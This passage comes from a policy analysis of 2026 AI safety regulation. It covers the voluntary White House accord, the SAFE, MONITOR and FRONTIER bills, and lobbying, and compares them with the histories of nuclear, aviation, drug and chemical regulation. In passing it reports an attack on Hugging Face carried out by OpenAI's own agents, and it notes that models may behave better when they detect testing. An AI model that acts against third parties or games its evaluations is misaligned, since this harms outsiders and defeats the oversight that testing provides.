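Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and said AI companies should police themselves. His adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Mark Zuckerberg said they had agreed to develop "robust internal controls", and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that safety is how an industry earns trust. Amodei signed too, but told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

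The best argument for the accord is speed. The companies are due to have auditors three months after signing, whereas SB 53 took most of a year to pass and another three months to take effect. A promise can also cover matters that officials don't yet understand well enough to write into law. The text leaves room for later legislation, so Congress could learn from the audits which controls work.

Compared with aircraft or drug approval, however, the accord lacks three things. First, it states no acceptable level of risk, whereas the FAA tells manufacturers how rare a catastrophic failure must be. Even without setting a common figure, the accord could have required each company to state how much risk it would accept, as the EU's code of practice does.

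The accord also has no legal force of its own, so a company that breaks its promises faces no fine under it. The company might be fined under other laws, since the Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general can sue over deceptive statements. This is probably why WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. The threat of such lawsuits may make companies keep their promises, but it may also make them promise less.

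No public body can refuse a release under the accord, whereas an FAA official who doubts a manufacturer's evidence can withhold the certificate. An AI company's auditor reports to a committee of the company's board, which decides what to do. The administration's AI task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, can hold meetings and announce dates but cannot block a release. The accord also lacks the insurer and regulator that backed INPO, the nuclear industry's voluntary scheme. Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety, but gave no details of its powers.

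### How companies kept the 2023 commitments

In July 2023, seven companies set a precedent for the accord by making eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including testing models before release, protecting model weights from theft and letting outsiders report flaws. Nine more companies joined later. All of the accord's six signatories except xAI had also signed the commitments in 2023.

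Two years later Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. They turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and marked each company on what it had publicly disclosed about its behaviour. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The other five must therefore have averaged

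$$\frac{16 \times 17\%}{5} \approx 54\%.$$

These scores measure disclosure rather than safety. A company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score zero, and companies have good reasons to keep security details from potential thieves. Some signatories were not frontier developers, so the average is less informative about the largest companies. OpenAI's top score shows how limited the measure is, because the company had its worst known security failures a year later.

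The results still raise a concern about the accord. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies proactively disclose how they meet their commitments, in a form that others can verify. Regular meetings with the task force do not replace such disclosure. If the companies keep the auditors' findings private, a future study will also have to score the accord from press releases.

### Three bills in Congress

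Congress was considering much stricter rules by early December. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) announced the SAFE AI Act on 19 November, and a draft followed two weeks later. Its sponsors are two Democrats, Jacobs and Don Beyer, and one Republican, Celeste Maloy. Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. Trahan has also revised the FRONTIER Act, which no longer has Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim and colleagues compared the three bills.

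| | SAFE AI Act (draft) | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence before release | No general licence, but models must meet government standards | Yes | No, and no binding federal safety standards |
| Who tests | Government evaluators placed inside companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| When the government can stop a model | If a release looks unacceptably dangerous, and in emergencies | When it refuses approval, or judges a model dangerous | When it judges a model dangerous |
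| Stricter state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

All three bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department. MONITOR comes closest to drug approval, because a developer could not release an advanced model until the regulator approved it. SAFE is stricter about testing, because government employees would examine models before a company used them internally. Testing before internal use is directly relevant to the summer's incidents, and the use of government evaluators resembles the NRC's practice of stationing its own inspectors at nuclear plants.

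SAFE also stands out because it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Under it, Hugging Face could probably have claimed damages from OpenAI. Trahan put forward a separate liability bill in October. SAFE would also let the Commerce Department limit how fast a company's models gain new capabilities and require a set amount of human oversight, which could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

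The bill's start date is a serious weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other rules would begin 18 months after the bill became law, which would be December 2028 if Congress passed it in June 2027. Some delay is unavoidable because the regulator would have to hire evaluators and write standards, and the EU's experience shows what happens when standards come late. The July version of FRONTIER gave its new regulator 180 days to write each of its main rules, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), but it left much less for the regulator to decide.

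That version relied on private checkers. According to Policy Gradients, which supported the bill, a licensed verification organisation would judge whether the largest developers' safety frameworks were adequate, and an auditor would certify that each large developer followed its own. Checking adequacy is an important addition to California's approach, which enforces whatever framework a company writes. The bill's summary also lists loss of control as a reportable incident without mentioning death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted.

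Private verifiers can update their methods faster than an agency can rewrite a rule, and they can pay engineers more. But if developers choose and pay the verifiers, the verifiers will be as dependent on them as Boeing's representatives were on Boeing, so the government would have to be willing to revoke a verifier's licence. MONITOR avoids part of this problem by letting the regulator decide on release.

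### The pressures on both sides

The industry has spent heavily on politics, though not all on the same side. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). That is about 14 times what OpenAI spent on lobbying in 2024. Leading the Future, a group of campaign committees that opposes strict state rules, raised about $125 million in 2025 from donors who included the Brockmans and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

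A company can support regulation in public and still prefer a weak version of it. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, OpenAI advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, but by 2024 it was opposing SB 1047. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it even harder, legally, to stop a dangerous release.

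The administration's main public argument against strict rules is rivalry with China. The title of its July 2025 AI plan begins with "Winning the Race", and the May 2026 signing collapsed over fear of losing a lead. But security can also be a reason for control. The administration used export law to restrict Anthropic's models, and it tests for hacking ability because an enemy could use it. Rivalry therefore seems to weaken rules that slow companies down and strengthen rules that keep models away from foreigners.

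Public opinion, however, favors more caution. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55% thought slowing development would be good. According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a July statement asking the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

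Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. WilmerHale's count, which is missing a few seats, gave them a majority of 256 to 169 in the House and 55 to 44 in the Senate. AI was a prominent issue, but candidates mostly talked about jobs, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Voters angry about a data centre may not want a licensing system for frontier models, and a party could satisfy many of them without creating one.

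The new majorities are also too small to pass a strict law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats would need about five Republicans. To override a Trump veto, they would need about 12 Republicans in the Senate and 34 in the House. Republicans could demand preemption in return, and Hashim and Irwin quote the policy analyst Adam Thierer as saying there will be no national framework without it. The three current bills leave out preemption, but their sponsors may have to reconsider.

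### The dilution test

The repeal of Biden's order meets all three conditions. The order required developers to report safety tests. Trump removed that duty after a campaign financed partly by people who objected to it, and no new finding had shown that the models were less dangerous. He had openly promised the repeal, so voters could judge it, but pressure from elected officials also counts under the test. The loss was moderate because the order had required developers to report information rather than meet any level of safety.

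By early December 2026, the attempts at preemption had not yet weakened any frontier safety standard. Congress rejected or stalled every version, and California's law remained in force. The December 2025 order may have encouraged New York to weaken the RAISE Act, but Governor Hochul was already negotiating changes, and no document shows that the order influenced them.

The June 2026 order raised the standard, because the government previously had no regular way to examine a model before release. Officials' talk of an "FDA for AI" suggests that some wanted a stricter one. But the May draft already ruled out mandatory licensing, so there is no stricter text to compare the final order with. Trump's decision to postpone the signing is evidence of political pressure, but it is unclear what that pressure changed.

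Because the accord added to what companies had already promised, the only useful comparison is with the standard for comparable hazards, and the accord is plainly weaker. The difficulty of measuring AI risk can't explain why the promises are voluntary or why nobody can refuse a release, since the administration had restricted Anthropic's models only three months earlier. Trump's stated preference for self-policing is a political reason, and donors to his allies ran some of the companies that benefited. The accord is therefore a probable case of political pressure keeping a standard low, but no known record shows that the companies talked the White House out of something stricter.

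The December 2026 texts of SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER can serve as baselines for judging any law that Congress passes in 2027. If the law drops the government's own testing or the power to block a model, its sponsors will have to point to evidence that the danger or the cost has changed since those bills were written.

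## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The bills before Congress in December 2026 face pressures that have weakened safety rules in the past. The table compares the seven cases, with medicines and chemicals on separate rows because Congress treated them so differently. Most of the entries are judgements, and several cases include decisions that had different outcomes.

| Case | Direction of pressure | Trigger | Independence of the regulator | Visibility of victims | Ease of measuring the risk | Foreign competition | Did politics weaken a standard? |
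|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Down, up after 1979, down since 2025 | Accidents; later, demand for electricity | Low in the US until 1974 and in Japan until after 2011; falling in the US since 2025 | High, though radiation killed few | Moderate | Minor until 2025 | Yes at Fukushima and on small containments; no on the 1988 cooling rule |
| Aviation | Down until 2018, up in 2020, down in 2022 | Two crashes | Moderate; Boeing's staff did most checks | Very high | Good for equipment, poor for pilots' reactions | Strong, but mainly on Boeing itself | Yes for the 2018 law and the 2022 exemption; no for MCAS |
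| Cars | Down from 1971 to 1981, then up | Lobbying; later, a court ruling and buyers' demand | Low | Low; many deaths, but scattered | Good | Moderate | Yes for airbags; mostly no so far for driverless cars |
| Medicines | Up in 1938 and 1962, down for some drugs since the 1980s | Poisonings and birth defects; later, AIDS | Fairly high | Very high | Good, through trials | Minor | No for the main laws; nearly for Aduhelm |
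| Chemicals | Mostly down until 2016, then up | Lobbying; later, state laws | Low; the White House could block rules | Moderate; illness came decades later | Good for asbestos, poor for most others | Minor | Yes for asbestos in 1984; probably for the 1976 law |
| AI: US states | Down | Industry campaigns | No regulator in California; a new office in New York | Low | Poor | Minor | Yes for the RAISE amendment and the SB 1047 veto |
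| AI: European Union | Down | Late standards; business and American pressure | Moderate | Low | Poor | Strong | Probably for the 2023 compromise; unclear for the 2026 delay |
| AI: US federal government | Down in 2025, mixed in 2026 | A new president; later, Mythos and the agent incidents | Low; the White House decides | Low | Fair for hacking, poor for the rest | Strong, in both directions | Yes for the repeal of Biden's order; probably for the accord |

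In the best-documented American cases, the regulator wanted a stricter standard but someone more powerful prevailed. Nixon overruled the Transportation Department on airbags, OMB blocked EPA's asbestos bans, and Congress passed the 2018 delegation clauses despite the FAA's warning. Capture in the usual sense, where an agency comes to serve its industry, describes Japan's nuclear regulator much better. Making an AI regulator independent would therefore give only partial protection, because the agency might resist pressure from the White House but would still have to follow acts of Congress.

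### Concentrated industry interests

Wilson's theory predicts weaker rules where a few firms bear most of the cost. Cars, asbestos and the state AI bills fit this prediction well. But a well-organised industry faced costs in every case in the table, including those where standards rose, so the theory alone can't explain the differences.

Medicines fit the explanation worst. The drug industry won in June 1962, when officials agreed to weaken Kefauver's bill, but lost four months later. In the 1980s, dying patients led the campaign to loosen drug approval. The explanation is better at predicting which clauses survive. Drugmakers had to accept a requirement to prove that their drugs worked, which newspapers were following, but they kept their patents. New York's AI law kept its 72-hour reporting deadline, but the deadline no longer applies to most of the incidents it had covered.

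### Disasters

The drug laws, the reforms after Three Mile Island and the 2020 aviation law all support the common view that safety rules follow disasters. The European Union fits this pattern least well, because it adopted the strictest AI law of any large government without a disaster comparable to thalidomide or the MAX crashes. Lawsuits can also lead to stricter rules, as disasters do. Viscusi (2024) describes how regulators treated asbestos laxly until a wave of lawsuits spurred EPA and OSHA to impose strict standards, which some observers thought excessive.

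Famous reforms are a poor guide to how often disasters lead to stricter rules, because disasters that changed nothing tend to be forgotten. Several researchers have tried to study the question systematically.

Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts*, studied votes in the House of Representatives after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the Exxon Valdez oil spill, the Bhopal gas leak in India and the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State. Of the 380 environmental votes in the data, which ran from 1973 to 2002, 15 concerned bills tied to one of these events. Kahn compared each member's votes on those 15 bills with the same member's votes on other environmental bills in the same year, and found that members were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmentalists' side on the disaster bills.

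The likely reason is that environmentalists in Congress used the disasters to propose more ambitious laws. Sponsors of the disaster bills had voted for environmental protection 73% of the time, compared with 57% for sponsors of other bills, and the gap in support almost vanished once Kahn accounted for the sponsors' voting records. Corporate donations also mattered. Members who took nothing from corporations were 5.7 points more likely to support a disaster bill than other environmental bills, and each extra 10 points in the corporate share of a member's donations reduced that support by 7.5 points. Attention also faded. Three Mile Island came up 52 times in congressional hearings in 1979 and 1980, but only three times in 1987 and 1988.

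Kahn measured support for bills, not how strict the resulting laws were. Congress passed major laws after Love Canal and the Exxon Valdez spill. A bill can lose some votes because it is ambitious and still make the rules much stricter than before.

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) combined records of 10,976 floods, storms, earthquakes and other natural hazards with the scores that 85 countries gave themselves, from 1 to 5, on 22 goals for reducing disaster risk. Countries hit unusually hard between 2007 and 2011 did not improve more than others over the next four years, whether the damage was measured by the number of events, deaths, people affected or economic losses. Chile improved by 0.85 points after heavy losses, while Japan reported no change after the 2011 tsunami. But Japan did replace its nuclear regulator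 after Fukushima, so the scores miss some important reforms. They also rely on governments' assessments of their own work, and floods, unlike AI systems, have no manufacturer to regulate.

The best-designed study concerns guns. Mass shootings happen at more or less random times, so *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2019) could compare states that had just had one with states that had not. It covers 20,409 gun bills and 3,199 gun laws from 1990 to 2014. Two people who did not know the study's purpose judged whether each law tightened or loosened the rules. A mass shooting led to 15% more gun bills in that state the next year. In states with Republican legislatures, the number of laws that loosened gun rules roughly doubled. There was no significant increase in laws that tightened them, though both judges agreed that a law clearly tightened or loosened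 the rules for only 37% of the laws.

Banking gives more support to the view that disasters bring stricter rules. Romano's *The Crisis Driven Politics of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* compares important American banking laws passed in response to crises with those that were not, and finds that political conditions around the crisis laws favoured large increases in regulation. News coverage was heavier, legislators were more liberal, and the House majority was more often big and united enough to act alone. A study of 15 extreme weather events in the United States, described in Inquirer Technology's *Strong media coverage of natural disasters encourages policy change* (2020), also found that policy changed more when more people died and the media paid more attention. But the responses described in *Policy Shock*, by Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, range from stricter standards to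 cosmetic changes that hide inaction.

Disasters therefore seem to lead fairly reliably to attention and bills, but to stricter laws only when the people in power already want them. The attack on Hugging Face has followed this pattern so far. It led to several bills within five months, and their chances depend on a president who prefers self-policing.

### National rivalry

Fear of China comes up constantly in arguments about AI, but foreign competition played a smaller part in the older cases. Henry Ford II warned Nixon about imported cars, and competition from Airbus pushed Boeing to rush a design. Those were rivalries over sales, and governments did not think losing them would endanger their countries.

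Asbestos fits this explanation worst. The Canadian government lobbied OMB because it wanted Americans to keep buying Canadian asbestos, so the United States weakened the rule partly for the benefit of a foreign supplier. The state AI laws also fit poorly, since California and New York weakened their bills mainly under pressure from American companies.

At the federal level, rivalry with China has pushed safety standards both up and down, and it may push them up again. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. If Chinese developers have to take more precautions, it becomes harder to argue that American precautions would give China the lead. Rivalry can also favour releasing models more freely. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026) describes legislation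 that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

### Weak measurement of risk

All three AI cases fit the explanation that regulators can't easily enforce a limit on something they can't measure. Cars fit it least well, because NHTSA could measure the forces on a dummy in a crash test and officials had estimates of the lives at stake, yet the airbag rule still took more than twenty years to reach every new car.

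Poor measurement also does less damage where the maker bears the burden of proof, as with medicines. It can't explain the differences among the AI laws either. EU officials can't measure the risk from a frontier model any better than California officials can, yet the EU kept nearly all its requirements and California dropped outside audits.

### Where AI differs from the precedents

AI changes much faster than any of the older products. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) says that a capability that is expensive today should cost about a tenth as much within a year. At that rate, a capability that costs $100 million to train would cost about $1 million two years later, and a law covering only models that cost over $100 million would miss the cheaper version. A law with a fixed computation threshold would instead cover more and more small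 companies as they crossed it. Ball therefore prefers to regulate frontier companies, including their research practices and internal models, instead of individual models.

Frontier AI developers are few, so a regulator can find them easily, but they also employ most of the people who understand the technology. The FAA had a similar problem with Boeing. Boeing employees knew about the test pilot's slow reaction and did not pass it on, whereas an AI developer may have nobody who knows the decisive fact, which would make a duty to disclose less useful. The Financial Times' *It’s clear we won’t regulate AI for safety’s sake* quotes Amodei's admission that developers do not understand how their own creations work.

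There is also no agreed test of whether a model is safe. A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested than it would in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars did the same in emissions tests until 2015, but engineers had programmed them to, and investigators could find the code. An AI model can behave this way without anyone programming it to, and the behaviour is much harder to find.

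Some of the harm from AI may be impossible to undo. In 1937 the FDA recovered nearly all of the poisonous elixir, but no agency can recover an open-weight model once people have downloaded it and removed its safeguards. Older industries caused lasting harm too, since asbestos remains in many buildings, but a downloaded model can also be copied. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a British government estimate from July 2026 that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. A rule that kept a closed model off the market might therefore delay the spread of its hacking abilities by only about half a year, unless governments also dealt with open models. Even that delay would give defenders time to fix some weaknesses. *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* (Hall,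 2026) presents Chinese open models as showing the limits of safeguards that a developer controls.

Finally, some leading AI companies ask for regulation. *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Amodei wrote on 12 September 2026 that the leading laboratories must improve their models more slowly, and that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly expressed support. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reported that month that OpenAI was the company most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate.

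The rest of the industry is less keen on regulation. In July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and more than 20 other companies warned against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models (Su, 2026, *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*). KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) found start-up founders and investors delighted with the White House's approach. A divided industry is easier to regulate than a united one, but such divisions aren't new. GM was more willing than Ford to accept the airbag rule, and the chemical industry asked for a stronger federal law to escape state ones.

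### Whether capture would make AI rules too strict

Many critics fear that the leading companies want strict rules to shut out smaller rivals and open models. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, a November report in Tom's Hardware, Stokel-Walker (2026) points out that the big American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models erode their commercial advantage. Joe Lonsdale thinks the rules favoured by Anthropic and OpenAI could create an oligopoly, according to Open Magazine's *AI Safety or Market Control* (2026). His complaint carries some weight because he has invested in Anthropic and would profit from such an oligopoly.

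The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites as a precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided which American airlines could fly which routes and approved no new major carrier in 40 years. But the board controlled competition and prices, while a separate agency dealt with safety. Its history is a good reason not to let an AI regulator consider whether the market needs another developer, though it provides little evidence about whether safety tests keep newcomers out.

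The cost of safety rules can burden small companies more than large ones. If getting a model approved cost $5 million, that would be 1% of a year's revenue for a company with $500 million, and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. A start-up with no revenue would have to raise the money before it could sell anything. Developers who release open models face a further difficulty, because they can't monitor how people use a model after downloading it.

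So far, legislators have mostly spared small companies. The Nation (2024) noted that SB 1047 would have covered very few model builders. SB 53 also concentrates on large companies, and TechCrunch's *Why California's SB 53 might provide a meaningful check* (2025) reports that Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which suggests that the bill was not a device to protect the leading companies. Lovely's *The Tech Industry is the Biggest Blocker to Meaningful AI Safety Regulations* concludes, contrary to Lonsdale, that the industry mainly prevents rules.

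Reversing the dilution test gives a test for excessive strictness. A rule meets it if the rule is stricter than an earlier draft or than the rules for a comparable hazard, if incumbents pushed for the extra strictness, and if evidence about risk does not explain it. No AI law now in force in the United States or Europe clearly meets these conditions. The most likely future candidate is the antitrust exemption that leading laboratories have requested so that they can agree to slow down together. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. A slowdown would protect the leaders only if it also restrained their rivals, who could otherwise catch up. A licensing law combined with the exemption could restrain them.

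Ball proposes instead that private bodies, authorised and overseen by the government, certify developers that volunteer. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. Several certifiers would compete, so no single agency could decide who may enter the market. Ball includes safeguards against a race to the bottom, but a certifier that needs customers still has a reason to be lenient. Protecting developers from lawsuits also has a drawback, since lawsuits helped to tighten the asbestos rules when regulators had done little. The protection would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's own agents carried it out and no customer was involved.

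The legal research group LawAI has replied to Ball and other critics of the state bills, who complained of vague terms, overstretched officials and burdens on small open-source developers. The group doesn't think these complaints are exactly wrong, but it worries that they easily become objections to any law. Every new safety law contains untested terms, and no state has AI experts to spare. A critic who wants some regulation should therefore say which wording or exemption would be acceptable.

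A law can also be both strict and weak. One that demanded a thousand pages of documents but gave nobody the power to block a release would burden small companies without protecting the public much. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026) and *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (Wheeler, 2026) both conclude that the government should not leave the design of the rules to the leading companies. People who fear weak rules and people who fear an oligopoly can agree on that.

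### Whether regulating computation feels unnatural

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI risk, suggests on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet that AI escapes regulation because it runs on computers, an explanation that has little to do with lobbying. In Grace's view, people feel that ideas and information should be free and can't do anything by themselves, so regulating the movement of numbers seems both hopeless and overbearing. Grace doubts that governments would leave companies alone if they were breeding new animals that could match humans at many tasks.

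California offers a rough test of Grace's idea. The state could take Waymo's cars off the freeways but had no comparable power over OpenAI's models. Both products are software, but only Waymo's, which moves a two-tonne car, needs a permit. This fits the idea, though Waymo also entered an industry where drivers and vehicles had needed licences for decades.

A reader of the blog objected that banking mostly happens online and is among the most regulated parts of the economy. Grace had already allowed for exceptions involving money or Europe, which cover banking but make the theory harder to refute. Encryption is a better counterexample, because until 1996 the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. But the policy also met the resistance that Grace describes, and a federal judge ruled that year that source code is a form of speech.

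The same reader thought that AI has few rules simply because it is new. The Financial Times column gives similar examples, including cigarettes, which governments were slow to restrict after scientists linked them to cancer in the 1950s. If newness is the reason, rules for AI would tighten as the technology ages, whatever form it takes. If the reason is instead that AI is computation, governments would regulate robots and driverless cars strictly but remain reluctant to regulate equally dangerous chatbots.

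Either theory could explain why AI began with few rules. Neither explains why legislators removed audits from SB 53 after Wiener had added them, because computation seemed just as real in September 2025 as it had in July. Grace's idea is therefore an alternative to the political explanation mainly in cases where nobody drafted a strict rule.

### The limits of the comparison

Young industries usually start with weak rules. American steamboats carried paying passengers from 1807, but Congress did not create an effective system of boiler inspection until 1852. Cars were on sale for about 70 years before the 1966 safety law, and the federal government began licensing aircraft 23 years after the first powered flight. California's AI law, SB 53, took effect just over three years after the release of ChatGPT. Comparing AI rules with today's aviation rules therefore overstates the effect of political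 pressure. Nuclear power is the main exception, because it grew out of a weapons programme and the government controlled it from the start.

An industry's newness is a problem mainly for comparisons between industries, such as the one between the 2026 accord and aircraft certification. It matters much less when a final rule is compared with an earlier draft of the same rule, because the industry is about the same age in both cases.

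Most of the cases are also American. The United States has powerful courts, aggressive litigation and unusually open records, including a president's tapes. Lobbying may be just as effective in countries where officials and companies settle matters privately, but historians would find less evidence of it. Japan's case is well documented only because parliament set up a special commission after the accident.

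A more serious problem is that famous failures are more likely to be written about. Suppose politics weakened 10 of 100 safety rules, and historians wrote about eight of those ten but only four of the other 90. Two-thirds of the 12 histories would then describe political weakening, although the true rate was one in ten. The cases can therefore show how politics weakens safety rules, but not how often. Estimating the rate would require a sample of rules chosen before anyone knew how they turned out. Love's study of 854 federal rules comes closest, but it measured how agencies responded to comments, not whether the rules became weaker.
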